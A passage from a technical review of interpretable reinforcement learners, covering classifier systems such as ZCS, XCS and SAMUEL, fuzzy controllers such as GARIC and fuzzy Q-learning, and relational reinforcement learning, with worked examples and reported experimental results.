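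Because a distant cell has so few rules, the genetic algorithm can easily delete the last one. Covering then creates a replacement with a random action, which is wrong seven times out of eight. The animal repeats the wrong move until the new rule is weak enough for covering to try again. This can make one trial very long, but it doesn't explain hundreds of bad trials in a row, because by the time the animal reaches the food, it has a rule with the correct move in every cell on its way.

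Cliff and Ross attributed the long failures mainly to overgeneral rules. Most cells in the corridor look alike, with trees on six sides and openings on two. The second and seventh cells from the food, for example, differ in only two of the eight surrounding squares. A rule with # in the positions for those squares matches both cells, but the correct move is south in the second and north in the seventh. If the rule's action is "south," it earns plenty of credit in the second cell and is then strong enough to be chosen over the correct rules in the seventh. Its strength falls only after many wrong moves.

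Cliff and Ross got these results with Wilson's original settings, which they deliberately left unchanged. A discount factor of 0.9 would have reduced the ratio from 85 to about 4. Bull reports that later researchers got optimal performance from ZCS on several well-known test problems, but found it particularly sensitive to some of its settings. Cliff and Ross also saw similar collapses outside grids, when the simulated animal moved through continuous space and used a single obstacle as a landmark.

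### How Cliff and Ross found the cause

The readable rules helped Cliff and Ross diagnose a collapse in the 13-cell corridor. They first plotted the moves that ZCS preferred in each cell during the collapse, and found that it strongly favoured wrong moves beyond the seventh cell. They then inspected the rules responsible, which were much stronger than rules newly created by covering and general enough to match cells near the food as well. Together, the rules' strengths and conditions indicated that they had received their credit near the food.

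In a demonstration of this effect, ZCS was trained in a four-cell corridor and then placed in the 18-cell version. Rules learned in the first four cells strongly recommended wrong moves in eight cells that ZCS had never encountered. In the last cell, an overgeneral rule happened to recommend the right move.

Researchers can plot a neural network's preferred moves in the same way, and would see that its move in the seventh cell was wrong. With ZCS, they could also check the condition of the rule behind the wrong move against every other cell. They can't use a network's weights to trace a mistake in one cell to a success in another as directly.

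But being able to read the rules did not help Cliff and Ross foresee the problem. They expected ZCS to master the corridor and looked for a cause only after it had failed. Their task was also unusually easy to inspect, with 400 rules, at most 18 cells and a known correct move in each cell. Correcting the bad rules by hand would have helped only briefly, because the genetic algorithm would have kept breeding similar ones from the strong rules near the food. Cliff and Ross recommended changing the score instead, and saw promise in Wilson's newest system, which based a rule's fitness on the accuracy of its predictions.

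## How far did later classifier systems repair the faults?

Cliff and Ross saw promise in XCS, the "eXtended Classifier System", which Wilson published in 1995. XCS breeds new rules from those that predict reward most accurately, so a rule that reliably leads to no reward is as good a parent as one that reliably leads to a large reward. Bull links a revival of the field to XCS, which became the most studied classifier system. It largely solved the problem of strong overgeneral rules in tasks where every decision is rewarded immediately, but overgeneral rules remained a serious problem in tasks with long chains of decisions.

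### One cycle of XCS

Wilson replaced Holland's single strength with three main numbers for each rule. The prediction, p, estimates the reward that follows the rule's action, including discounted later rewards. The error, ε (epsilon), is a running average of how far the prediction misses. The fitness, F, measures how accurate the rule is compared with the rules that act alongside it. One cycle goes like this:

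1. XCS collects all the rules that match the sensor readings. This is the match set. If it is empty, XCS creates a matching rule by covering, as ZCS did.
2. For each action, XCS averages the predictions of the matching rules that recommend it, giving fitter rules more weight.
3. It chooses an action. During training it typically picks at random about half the time, and otherwise takes the action with the highest average.
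4. The matching rules that recommended the chosen action form the action set.
5. XCS carries out the action and updates the rules in the action set.
6. Every so often, the genetic algorithm breeds two parents from the action set. If the population is full, XCS deletes rules from anywhere in it to make room.

The update in step 5 uses the same target as Q-learning:

P = reward + γ × (highest average prediction in the next state)

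XCS has to see the next state before it can calculate this, so in a task with several steps it updates each action set one step late. Each rule in the set then changes as follows:

ε ← ε + β(|P − p| − ε)

p ← p + β(P − p)

κ = 1 if ε is below ε₀, and otherwise κ = α(ε₀/ε)^ν

F ← F + β(κ/Σκ − F)

Here β sets how far each number moves, and κ (kappa) is the rule's accuracy. The sum Σκ runs over the whole action set, so fitness follows a rule's share of the accuracy there. A rule counts as fully accurate while its error stays below the threshold ε₀. Above the threshold, α and ν (nu) determine how steeply accuracy falls. (This α has nothing to do with the learning rate in Q-learning.)

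Suppose the threshold is 10, α is 0.1 and ν is 5. A rule with an error of 9 has an accuracy of 1. A rule with an error of 20 has an accuracy of

0.1 × (10/20)⁵ = 0.1/32 ≈ 0.003

Wilson arrived at this formula in stages, which Kovacs, Edakunni and Brown (2011), in *Accuracy Exponentiation in UCS and its Effect on Voting Margins*, reconstructed partly from his letters. His first version gave every rule above the threshold the same low accuracy, so the genetic algorithm could not favor slightly inaccurate rules over very inaccurate ones. In the version he published in 1995, accuracy fell exponentially as error increased. By mid-1998 he had switched to the power function above, because discounting makes both predictions and their errors very small far from the reward. With the power function, doubling an error above the threshold always divides accuracy by 32, whether from 20 to 40 or from 200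 to 400.

### The robot and its charger again

With Holland's scoring, the delivery robot drove away from its charger two-thirds of the time when its battery was low, because the overgeneral rule "1## → right" earned so much from deliveries. Suppose the robot now runs XCS, with its rewards multiplied by 100 to suit a threshold of 10. A delivery earns 1,000 and docking earns 300. If the robot explores at random, the relevant rules settle at roughly these values:

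| Rule | Prediction | Error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1#1 → left | 300 | 0 | 1 |
| 1#0 → right | 1,000 | 0 | 1 |
| 1#1 → right | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1## → right | 500 | 500 | 0.0000000003 |

When the battery is low, two rules recommend going right. One predicts 500 but has almost no fitness. The other predicts 0 and has nearly all the fitness, so the weighted average for going right is close to 0. The prediction for going left is 300, so the robot goes left and docks.

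This works only if the more specific rules exist. Fitness compares a rule with others that recommend the same action in the same situation. Lanzi, a researcher at the Politecnico di Milano, pointed out that a rule with no such rivals gets high fitness even if it is inaccurate. If the robot had only "1#1 → left" and "1## → right", it would expect 500 from going right and would still drive away from the charger. The genetic algorithm would first have to produce a more specific rule such as "1#1 → right".

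A drawback of XCS is that it is designed to predict the result of every action in every situation, so much of its population consists of accurate rules for actions it should never take. A person who read the rival rule "1#1 → right" without its prediction of 0 would think it was bad advice.

### Why accurate rules become general

Accuracy alone would favour very narrow rules, since a rule that covers a single sensor reading has few chances to be wrong. XCS counters this by choosing parents within the action set but deleting rules from the whole population. The rules "111 → left" and "1#1 → left" are equally accurate, but the second joins an action set whether the lamp is on or off, so it gets about twice as many chances to breed and gradually displaces the first. The even more general "1## → left" does not take over, because it earns 300 when the battery is low and nothing when it is full,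 and the resulting error of 150 cuts its accuracy to about one ten-millionth.

Wilson called this idea his generalization hypothesis. Martin Butz and colleagues later worked out the size of the effect for a random population. If a fraction s of the symbols in the population's conditions are 0 or 1 rather than #, the average fraction in an action set is

s/(2 − s)

When s is one half, this equals one third, so the rules eligible to breed are noticeably more general than the population as a whole.

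XCS also addresses the crowding of rules that Cliff and Ross found near the food in their corridor. The genetic algorithm runs in an action set only if enough time has passed since the set's rules last bred, so frequent situations don't produce offspring every time they occur. XCS is also more likely to delete rules from large action sets, which leaves more room for rules in rarely visited places.

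### The multiplexer

The standard test of whether XCS finds such rules is the 6-bit multiplexer, a logic puzzle. The first two bits give the address of one of the other four, and the answer is the value of that bit. In 100010, the address 10 points to the third of the remaining bits, which is 1.

The rule "10##1# → 1" covers this case and seven others, and predicts a reward of 1,000. The rule "10##1# → 0" covers the same eight inputs and predicts 0. With four addresses, two values of the selected bit and two possible answers, 16 such rules cover all 128 combinations of input and answer without overlapping. Eight of them would be enough to solve the puzzle, because the other eight only identify wrong answers.

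Larger multiplexers have longer addresses. The number of rules needed grows slowly, while the number of possible conditions explodes:

| Multiplexer | Possible inputs | Rules in a complete solution | Possible conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 bits | 64 | 16 | 729 |
| 11 bits | 2,048 | 32 | 177,147 |
| 20 bits | about 1 million | 64 | about 3.5 billion |
| 37 bits | about 137 billion | 128 | about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ |

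XCS can cope with such growth only if partly correct rules guide it towards better ones. According to Bull, Butz proved that XCS can, with high probability, learn certain logical problems whose answers depend on combinations of a limited number of inputs in polynomial time, so the time needed does not grow exponentially with the size of the problem. The starting rules must be general enough to cover the inputs, yet specific enough for some to be visibly more accurate than others.

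The multiplexer suits rules unusually well because a short list of them describes it exactly. In 1990, Bonelli and colleagues found that NEWBOOLE, a classifier system that predates XCS, learned the 6-bit and 11-bit versions faster than a neural network did. But the learner receives its reward immediately after each answer, and every input is a noise-free 0 or 1, so success on the multiplexer is little evidence that a system could control a robot.

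### Long chains and continuous inputs

When inputs are continuous, a rule usually specifies a range for each one, such as "speed between 0.2 and 0.6". *XCS Classifier System with Experience Replay* (Stein, Maier and colleagues, 2020) tested XCS on a 6-bit multiplexer with real numbers in place of bits. Sixteen rules would still suffice if the ranges were right, but XCS ended with about 410 and earned 926 of a possible 1,000 per answer. In another test, XCS had to name the colour at any point in a 16-by-16-pixel picture of the video-game character Mario. It used about 2,760 rules, more than the 1,792 rows needed for a table pairing each of the 256 pixels with each of the seven colours.

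Long chains of decisions cause a different problem, because values far from the reward are so small that a faulty rule's errors can fall below XCS's error threshold. In the 14-cell corridor, with a reward of 1,000 and the discount factor of 0.71 that ZCS used, the correct move is worth about 11.7 in the furthest cell and 16.4 in the second-furthest. Suppose a rule recommends the correct move in the second-furthest cell but leaves the animal standing still in the furthest one, which is worth 8.3. The rule predicts about 12 and misses by about 4 each time. With a threshold of 10, XCS treats the rule as perfectly accurate, although it is wrong in half of the cells it covers. A lower threshold would catch it, but would also penalise good rules near the food while their predictions were still settling.

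Stein and colleagues emphasise another cause, which is that an agent in a sequential task visits some states far more often than others. XCS can measure a rule's accuracy only in the states the agent visits, so a rule that would be wrong across a large region can keep a low error if the agent hardly ever goes there. The genetic algorithm then spreads the rule because it looks accurate and general. On a version of the mountain-car task with few rewards, XCS failed to find a solution in 29 of 30 runs. DQN, which stores its Q-values in a neural network, failed in three.

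Stein and colleagues had hoped to improve XCS with experience replay, a technique that had contributed to DQN's success. A program using replay stores past experiences and, after every step, learns from a few drawn at random. XCS stored up to 50,000 and drew four at each step. For each one, it updated the matching rules, and the genetic algorithm could run again.

This helped when rewards were immediate. On the Mario picture, the average reward rose from 880 to 945 and the number of rules fell by about a sixth. On the real-valued multiplexer, the reward rose from 926 to 958, but on a medical data set it fell slightly, from 996 to 989.

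On the sequential tasks, replay made the problem of overgeneral rules worse. The stored experiences came from the same lopsided set of states, so replaying them only made XCS treat the wrong rules as reliable sooner. To check this explanation, Stein and colleagues started the runs from states spread more evenly over the task, and XCS stopped failing on mountain car and on a 16-state chain. A simulator can easily be started in any state, but a physical robot seldom can. DQN matched or beat XCS in all the sequential experiments, and Stein and colleagues wrote that they did not yet fully understand why.

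XCS also has many settings. Kovacs and colleagues describe classifier systems as collections of interacting rules of thumb, which makes them hard to tune. They give the example of UCS, a version of XCS for labelled examples. It never did better than guessing on the 11-bit multiplexer with the setting ν at 5, the usual value in XCS, but reached 100 per cent accuracy on its training data with ν at 10 or more.

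### Breeding whole rule sets

Grefenstette avoided much of this by continuing to breed whole sets of rules, as he had with RUDI. He and his colleagues introduced their best-known system, SAMUEL, in 1990. Moriarty, Schultz and Grefenstette (2011), in *Evolutionary Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning*, give an example of one of its rules:

IF range = [35, 45] AND bearing = [0, 45] THEN SET turn = 16 (strength 0.8)

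SAMUEL runs each rule set in a simulator, measures its total reward and breeds from the best sets. Rules within a set also have strengths, which settle conflicts between them. After each run, SAMUEL updates the average payoff of every rule that acted and the variance of that payoff, and then calculates

strength = average payoff − √variance

With this formula, a rule that earns 100 half the time and nothing otherwise has a strength of 50 − 50 = 0, while one that always earns 50 has a strength of 50.

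SAMUEL also edits rules based on experience. Suppose a weak, general rule covers ranges from 25 to 55 and bearings from 0 to 180, and acts in a successful run when the range is 40 and the bearing is 100. SAMUEL adds a narrower copy for ranges from 35 to 45 and bearings from 50 to 140, because the original may have been right in this case but too broad. When SAMUEL crosses two rule sets, it tries to keep together the rules that acted in sequence during successful runs.

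In an early test, SAMUEL learned to steer a simulated aircraft away from a missile, and succeeded at least 80 per cent of the time when the test conditions matched those in training. Later it learned to control a Nomad 200, a wheeled robot with sonar and infrared sensors. It started with rules its designers had written by hand, which got the robot to its goal in time and without a collision in 70 per cent of attempts. After 50 generations the figure was 93.5 per cent. In another task one robot had to herd a second into a "pasture", and success rose from 27 to 86 per cent over 250 generations. SAMUEL learned the rules in simulation, and the researchers then tested them on real robots.

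These tasks are harder than the mazes researchers usually used to test classifier systems. The readable format was useful because people could write the starting rules in SAMUEL's rule language. However, the figures compare SAMUEL with those starting rules, not with another learner.

Scoring whole policies also helps when different situations look identical to the sensors. Moriarty and colleagues set up a small task in which two states gave the same reading but required different actions. Q-learning averaged the two and settled on a policy worth 1.0 in every run. A genetic algorithm that bred whole policies, in this case plain tables, brought 80 per cent of its population to a policy worth 1.875, the best possible with those sensors. It did this by favouring policies that avoided the bad state, without ever learning to tell the two states apart.

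The same approach causes the drawbacks. SAMUEL learns in a simulator because some of the policies it tries will be terrible. It can also lose good rules for rare situations. If a rule is seldom needed, a harmful mutation in it hardly affects the total reward, so nothing stops the mutation from spreading.

### XCS against a successor to SAMUEL

In *Pittsburgh Learning Classifier Systems for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Bishop, Gallagher and Browne reported finding no earlier comparison of the two approaches on reinforcement-learning tasks. They built PPL-ST, a simplified descendant of SAMUEL, and compared it with XCS on FrozenLake, a grid of ice in which the agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. The agent may slip sideways instead of moving in its chosen direction. They used grids of 4 × 4, 8 × 8 and 12 × 12 cells, each with four levels of slipperiness, and ran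 each system 30 times on each of the 12 combinations.

PPL-ST did better than XCS on six of the twelve tests, worse on four and about the same on two. It won on all three grids when the ice was most slippery. This fits a weakness of accuracy-based fitness, since luck can make a good rule look inaccurate. If a correct move sometimes ends in a hole, the outcomes vary however narrow the rule is. Bishop and colleagues had given XCS a mechanism to estimate how much of the error comes from chance, but its performance still fluctuated. But greater slipperiness did not always favour PPL-ST. Two of its losses came on the largest grid at the lower slip rates.

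The rule sets differed much more in size. On one of the 8 × 8 grids, XCS used an average of 272 rules to select its preferred moves, while PPL-ST used 18. The agent has to choose a move in only 53 of that grid's cells, so XCS had about five rules per cell, and a list of the best move in each cell would have been shorter. PPL-ST did compress the policy, and it also performed better on this grid. But its rules are less simple than their number suggests, because the strength of each rule depends on a weighted sum of the agent's coordinates. Where rules overlap, a reader has to work out these sums to see which one determines the move.

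PPL-ST needed an enormous amount of practice to produce its small rule sets. On the largest slippery grids, it bred 672 rule sets at a time and ran each one 3,430 times per generation. Over 250 generations this came to about 576 million runs on a grid of 144 cells. XCS needed several orders of magnitude fewer. Bishop and colleagues gave both systems the same number of breeding events, not the same amount of experience, so the comparison favours PPL-ST wherever experience is hard to get. They also note that a rule must state a range for every input, so rules that are readable with two coordinates become hard to read with many inputs.

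### Data mining and rules with networks inside

Much of the work on XCS moved away from reinforcement learning. Bull singles out data mining, the search for patterns in existing records, as a particularly important application. Diagnosing a tumour from a patient's measurements takes one decision, and the right answer is already in the records, so long chains and uneven exploration hardly matter. In Stein and colleagues' experiments on a well-known set of breast-cancer records, the standard XCS earned an average of 996 out of 1,000.

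A system that is given the right answers can do without much of the machinery for learning from reward. Bernadó-Mansilla and Garrell-Guiu designed UCS for this case in *Accuracy-based Learning Classifier Systems* (2003). UCS scores a rule by the fraction of cases it classifies correctly. It keeps rules only for the right answers, so on the 6-bit multiplexer it would need eight rules where XCS needs 16. It learned faster than XCS on several benchmarks, but it can't learn from delayed rewards. Other researchers adapted XCS to find clusters in unlabelled data.

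The form of the rules also changed. Shoeleh, Majd and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge Representation in Learning Classifier Systems*, list conditions made from ranges, ellipsoids, logical formulas, program-like trees and neural networks. They consider Holland's notation of 0, 1 and # easy to analyse and understand, but it expresses relations between inputs poorly, and most real data sets contain continuous or mixed values. In XCSF, which Wilson introduced in the early 2000s, a rule can predict reward with a weighted sum of the inputs instead of a fixed number. One rule can then cover a region in which the reward rises steadily, but a reader has to interpret its weights.

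Preen and Bull (2021) took this furthest in *Deep Learning with a Classifier System*. Each of their rules consists of two neural networks. One determines from the input whether the rule applies, and the other, a deep network, produces the answer. They tested the system on MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. Earlier versions of XCS and UCS with more readable rules had reached between 91 and 95 per cent accuracy, while simple linear regression reaches 91.6 per cent. The system with networks inside its rules reached 98.37 per cent.

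Preen and Bull also ran a control in which every rule applied to every image, so that each network had to handle the whole task alone. It scored 98.53 per cent, so dividing the task among rules did not make the system more accurate, though it did cut the running time from 11.4 hours to about 3.7. The system now used its rules to choose which networks to run. At the start of training, each rule's condition was a network with a single hidden unit, but even that contained 787 numbers for an MNIST image of 784 pixels.

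## What did fuzzy and logic-based learners add?

Holland's symbols 0, 1 and # are a poor way to write "the pole is leaning slightly to the right" or "this block is on top of that one". Fuzzy rules handle the first statement by letting a condition be partly true. Logic rules handle the second by using variables that can stand for any object. Some designers of classifier systems borrowed these ideas. Shoeleh and colleagues list versions with fuzzy conditions from 1991 onwards and with logic conditions from 2005. Control engineers and logic programmers had their own reasons for learning such rules from reward, and they built learners quite different from classifier systems.

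### How fuzzy rules choose an action

The usual test for fuzzy learners is cart-pole. A cart runs along a track with a pole hinged on top, and the controller pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright. An engineer first covers each measurement with overlapping labels such as "zero" and "positive". Each label has a membership function, which gives the degree, from 0 to 1, to which the label fits a measurement. The simplest kind is a triangle:

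degree = 1 − (distance from the label's centre ÷ spread), but never below 0

The numbers below come from Berenji and Khedkar (1992), in *Learning and Tuning Fuzzy Logic Controllers Through Reinforcements*. For the angle of the pole, "zero" has its centre at 0 and a spread of 0.3 radians, about 17 degrees. "Positive" climbs from 0 at an upright pole to 1 at 0.3 radians. If the pole leans by 0.1 radians, the angle is "zero" to degree 0.67 and "positive" to degree 0.33. Suppose the pole is not rotating at that moment, so that "the angular velocity is zero" is fully true. Two rules then apply:

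- If the angle is positive and the angular velocity is zero, push with a medium positive force (10 newtons).
- If the angle is zero and the angular velocity is zero, push with zero force.

A rule fires to the degree of its weakest condition, so these fire to degrees 0.33 and 0.67. The controller takes the average of their forces, weighted by those degrees:

force = (0.33 × 10 + 0.67 × 0) ÷ (0.33 + 0.67) = 3.3 newtons

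(Berenji and Khedkar's own formulas give a slightly different figure, because they needed a smooth approximation to "the weakest condition".)

At 0.15 radians the force would be 5 newtons, and it grows smoothly as the pole leans further. Ordinary if-then rules would jump from 0 to 10 newtons at some threshold, which is a bad way to balance a pole. But neither rule contains the figure of 3.3 newtons, so to predict a push, a reader has to find every rule that fires and work out the average.

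### Tuning the labels with GARIC

Engineers had written fuzzy rules by hand since the 1970s, but getting the labels right took a lot of trial and error. Berenji and Khedkar's GARIC system starts with hand-written rules and adjusts the labels automatically. In the cart-pole task, its only feedback is a signal when the pole falls or the cart runs off the track.

One signal at the end of a long run doesn't show which push was at fault, so GARIC also trains a critic, a small neural network with 35 weights that predicts how well things will go from the current state. After each push, GARIC compares the new prediction with the old one:

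internal reward = failure signal + γ × new prediction − old prediction

GARIC also adds a random amount to each push, a large one if the last push went badly and a small one if it went well. It checks whether the critic's prediction rose or fell when the force last increased, and adjusts the centres and spreads of the labels accordingly. Each label moves in proportion to its influence on the push. In the example above, moving the centre of "medium positive force" by 1 newton would change the push by only 0.33 newtons, so that label gets a smaller correction than "zero force". GARIC never adds or removes a rule.

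The cart-pole version had 13 rules, nine for balancing the pole and four for positioning the cart, which used 23 labels in total. Berenji and Khedkar tested the learning by deliberately damaging labels. In one experiment they moved the centre of "zero force" from 0 to 5 newtons, which made balancing impossible. GARIC moved it back almost to 0, and on the 322nd trial it kept the pole up for 100,000 time steps, or about 33 minutes. With undamaged labels but a cart twice as heavy, it needed only two trials. The hand-written rules evidently contained most of the information the controller needed.

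Berenji's *Adaptive Fuzzy Systems in Computational Intelligence* describes two later uses of GARIC, both in simulation. In the first, GARIC used 31 rules to control the orientation of the Space Shuttle. It learned to keep the error within ±0.4 in fewer than ten trials, and within ±0.3 after five more. Whenever the error left the permitted band, a separate supervisory program brought it back, and this safeguard did not depend on anyone having read the rules. In the second, GARIC used 49 rules and learned to control the length of a tether between the Shuttle and a satellite in fewer than five trials.

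### When "zero" is more negative than "negative"

GARIC's tuning changed what the labels meant. These are the centres of seven of the nine force labels, in newtons, before and after the experiment with the damaged "zero":

| Label | Original centre | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| Positive medium | 10 | 8.25 |
| Positive small | 5 | 6.73 |
| Positive very small | 1 | 1.08 |
| Zero | 0 (moved to 5 for the test) | −0.18 |
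| Negative very small | −1 | −0.09 |
| Negative small | −5 | −7.28 |
| Negative medium | −10 | −9.72 |

After tuning, "zero" is a stronger negative push than "negative very small", and the gap between "small" and "medium" positive forces has shrunk from 5 newtons to 1.5. The controller still works well, and a tenth of a newton hardly matters to a one-kilogram cart. But someone who trusts the names in the rules will get the order of "zero" and "negative very small" wrong. With more tuning, or a task that tolerates less error, "high" could end up covering the same range as "medium".

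Berenji and Khedkar wrote that, with the rules fixed, "performance is the only objective criterion" of whether a label's definition is correct. But they did help readers by tuning each label for all the rules at once. An earlier system of Berenji's adjusted labels separately within each rule, so "small" could mean different things in different rules.

Designers can limit the drift, for example by forbidding the centres to change order. *KANFIS* (2026), a fuzzy system trained by gradient descent, addresses a related problem, "a common pathology" in which several rules converge on the same region of the input. Its training penalises pairs of rules that tend to fire together, and it aims for rules with only two or three conditions. The penalty keeps the rules distinct but can't ensure that their names still describe them accurately.

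### Fuzzy Q-learning

GARIC needs someone to write both halves of every rule. In *Fuzzy Q-learning* (Glorennec and Jouffe, 1997), the learner fills in the second half. The designer supplies the labels and a short list of possible actions, and the learner keeps a score for each action in each rule. Glorennec and Jouffe compared fuzzy Q-learning with a genetic algorithm at moving a cart to the centre of its track, and reported that fuzzy Q-learning was effective.

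Głowaty (2005) describes the procedure in *Enhancements of Fuzzy Q-Learning Algorithm*. Each rule that fires picks an action, usually the one with the highest score for that rule. The controller averages these actions as before, and averages their scores the same way to estimate the value of the combined action. It then uses the Q-learning error to correct the scores, dividing the correction among the rules according to how strongly each fired.

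Take the two cart-pole rules again. Suppose the first picks 10 newtons, with a score of 0.6, and the second picks 0 newtons, with a score of 0.9. The estimated value of the push is

0.33 × 0.6 + 0.67 × 0.9 = 0.8

If there is no reward and the best value in the next state is 0.5, then with γ = 0.9 the target is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the estimate of 0.8 was too high by 0.35. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first rule's score falls by about 0.012 and the second's by 0.023. This divides the correction more fairly than Holland's bucket brigade, which splits it equally, but a rule that fires strongly still gets most of the correction even when the weaker rule caused the error.

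Jouffe (1998), in *Fuzzy inference system learning by reinforcement methods*, used fuzzy Q-learning and a second method with a separate critic to steer a simulated boat across a river with a strong, uneven current. He also tested both methods on cart-pole and mountain car, where he reported better results than related methods in the literature. Both methods tuned only the rules' conclusions.

The finished rules fit in a table, but they can be hard to judge. Głowaty's task was to bring a ball to rest at the centre of a tilting beam. Five labels for the ball's position and five for its speed gave 25 rules, and five possible angles for each rule gave 5²⁵ possible controllers, about 3 × 10¹⁷. He compared the original algorithm with his own version, which could choose any angle within a range. Both learned the task in about 150 trials, yet in five of the 25 situations their rules tilt the beam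 in opposite directions. For a ball at rest on the positive side of the centre, one rule sets the angle to −45 degrees and the other to +22.5.

The learners may have rarely met some of these situations, or neighbouring rules may have made up for a bad one. A reader can't tell which from the table. It shows each rule's action, but judging whether that action is a mistake requires some knowledge of how the ball will move next.

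### The growth of the rule table

A table that covers every combination of labels grows exponentially with the number of inputs:

number of rules = labels per input ^ number of inputs

| Inputs | Rules with 5 labels per input |
|---|---|
| 2 | 25 |
| 4 | 625 |
| 6 | 15,625 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 |

Fuzzy Q-learning also needs a score for each action in each rule, so ten inputs and five actions would take nearly 49 million scores, and a camera image has thousands of inputs. The learner would have to visit each region often enough to get its scores right, and nobody could read the resulting rules.

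Rules can leave out inputs, as those in a classifier system do with the # symbol. GARIC handled the four inputs of cart-pole with 13 rules because nine of them ignored the cart. But its designers knew enough about the task to see that this would work. *Gradient-Based Neuroplastic Adaptation for Concurrent Optimization of Neuro-Fuzzy Networks* (2025) points out that GARIC and fuzzy Q-learning assume that experts can supply the fuzzy sets and rules by hand. The readable learners therefore worked best on problems people already understood.

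That is also where fuzzy control succeeded commercially. Berenji and Khedkar mention car transmissions, nuclear reactors and the subway in Sendai, Japan. The rules in these systems mainly imitated a skilled human operator. Fuzzy control is still used in products such as washing machines and rice cookers, and in industrial equipment such as cement kilns. Most of these controllers run rules that engineers wrote and tuned in advance, so they are evidence that fuzzy rules are useful, but not that it is useful to learn the rules from reward.

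### Fuzzy learners in 2025 and 2026

Cart-pole remains the usual test more than thirty years after GARIC. *Enhanced-FQL(λ), an Efficient and Interpretable RL with novel Fuzzy Eligibility Traces* (Jalaeian-Farimani, Xiong and Bascetta, 2026) improved fuzzy Q-learning by passing credit back over several steps at once and replaying short stretches of past experience. Averaged over five runs, the fuzzy learner reached the target score after 129 episodes, compared with 379 for DDPG, a well-known method that uses neural networks to choose continuous actions. Their final scores were close, at −159 for the fuzzy learner and −166 for DDPG.

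A fuzzy learner can compete with a neural network on a task with four inputs. The learner used three labels each for the cart's position and speed, seven for the pole's angle and five for its angular velocity, which makes 3 × 3 × 7 × 5 = 315 combinations. Each combination needed a score for each of five force labels, or 1,575 scores in all. Jalaeian-Farimani and colleagues call the method interpretable, but they recommend it only for problems of moderate size and acknowledge that earlier fuzzy Q-learning became slower and needed more computation as inputs and labels were added. They also proved that the learning converges under standard assumptions, though only to the best policy that the chosen labels can express.

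The obvious way to avoid the growth in rules is to have a neural network condense the inputs first. *On-Policy Optimization of ANFIS Policies Using Proximal Policy Optimization* (Shankar, Louw and Cohen, 2025) does this on cart-pole, training the whole controller with PPO, a standard method for training neural policies. All four runs ended with the maximum score of 500. The controller has only 16 fuzzy rules, but their conditions refer to 127 features computed by a network with about 17,000 parameters, whereas the conditions in GARIC's rules referred to the angle of the pole. A reader can't interpret a condition like "feature 83 is near 0.4" without knowing what feature 83 represents.

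Shankar and colleagues describe fuzzy systems as transparent, yet they plan to use SHAP or LIME, tools designed to explain opaque models, to find out which rules account for an action. Preen and Bull likewise traded away transparency when they put neural networks inside the rules of a classifier system.

Rules with readable inputs aren't always enough to explain a controller's choices either. In *Integrating AIRL-Based Reward Estimation into a Control Method Using Fuzzy Inference* (2026), the rules use ordinary labels, but each also has a learned weight. The controller adds up the rules' support for each action and then picks one by chance, with a "temperature" controlling how random the choice is. Readers therefore need the weights as well as the rules, just as they needed the strengths in Holland's systems.

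### Rules about objects

Fuzzy rules still describe the world as a fixed list of measurements. This works badly when the number of objects can change, as in the blocks world, a classic exercise in which a robot rearranges labelled blocks on a table. Three blocks have 13 possible arrangements, five have 501, and ten have 58,941,091. A classifier system would need a separate sensor for every statement of the form "block 3 is on block 5", and adding a block would require new sensors and rules.

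In *Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2001), Sašo Džeroski, Luc De Raedt and Kurt Driessens combined Q-learning with inductive logic programming, a family of methods for learning logical rules from examples. The conditions of these rules can contain variables. For instance, three rules are enough to put block a on block b:

- If a and b both have nothing on top of them, move a onto b.
- If X is above a and has nothing on top of it, move X to the table.
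- If X is above b and has nothing on top of it, move X to the table.

Because X can be any block, the same rules work with three blocks or three hundred. A reader can also see why the rules work, which is seldom possible with a table of scores.

To find such policies, the learner tried to reach the goal, worked backwards from the reward to calculate a Q-value for each move, and stored the moves as examples. It then used these examples to build a decision tree whose questions could contain variables, such as "is there a block above the one to be moved?"

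The Q-values did not carry over well to larger worlds, because they depend on the distance to the goal. If the goal is to take every tower apart, with a reward of 1 at the end and γ = 0.9, the first of the two moves needed for a three-block tower is worth 0.9. The first of the nine moves needed for a ten-block tower is worth only 0.9⁸, or about 0.43, even though it is the same kind of move. Džeroski and colleagues therefore used the Q-values to train a second tree that recorded only whether a move was the best one available, which often doesn't depend on the number of blocks. Relational learners trained on a mixture of worlds with three to five blocks could then work in a world with ten.

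### What relational learning cost

Someone has to define the relations used in these rules for the learner, such as "above", "on" and "has nothing on top of it". If the designers leave out a relation that the task requires, the learner may need a far longer and clumsier policy, or fail to find one. The right relations are obvious in the blocks world but not for a robot in a kitchen, where another program would also first have to find the objects in the camera image.

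Matching is also expensive. To check a classifier's condition, a computer compares two strings of symbols. To check a rule with variables, it may have to try every way of assigning objects to them:

possible assignments = number of objects ^ number of variables

The four variables in a rule can be assigned to blocks in 81 ways when there are three blocks and 10,000 ways when there are ten. The learner must also search these assignments for every candidate question while it builds the tree, and the original system built a new tree from all its examples after every episode. Driessens et al. replaced this rebuilding with a tree that grows as each new example arrives, in *Speeding up Relational Reinforcement Learning*.

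Logical decision trees are also sensitive to noise. A logical condition is either true or false, so an error in detecting from a camera image whether two blocks are touching can send the learner down the wrong branch. Q-learning adds more noise because its early estimates are mostly wrong. A learner that grows its tree during training has to choose the first questions using those estimates, and a bad question near the top affects everything below it.

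Some of the same researchers responded by giving up the tree. *Relational Instance Based Regression for Relational Reinforcement Learning* describes learners that store past examples and estimate the value of a new situation from the most similar ones, with various ways to save memory and time. Later versions used Gaussian processes, a statistical method that also relies on similarity to stored examples, and often did better than trees in the blocks world and on Tetris. All of these learners kept the relational description of the world, which lets a policy carry over to more objects, but they no longer produced readable rules. This fits the field's aims, as Saulières counts relational reinforcement learning among the areas motivated mainly by performance and generalisation.

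### Learning logic by gradient descent

More recent systems train logical policies in much the same way as neural networks. Gradient descent can adjust thousands of numbers at once, but it requires quantities that change smoothly, and a true-or-false condition jumps between two values. These systems therefore let conditions hold to a degree, as in fuzzy logic, and give each candidate rule a weight that training can raise or lower. Suppose a game-playing agent has the rule "jump if an enemy is close". If an object is an enemy to degree 0.9 and close to degree 0.8, the condition might hold to degree 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Training then raises the rule's weight if jumping in such situations tends to increase the agent's reward.

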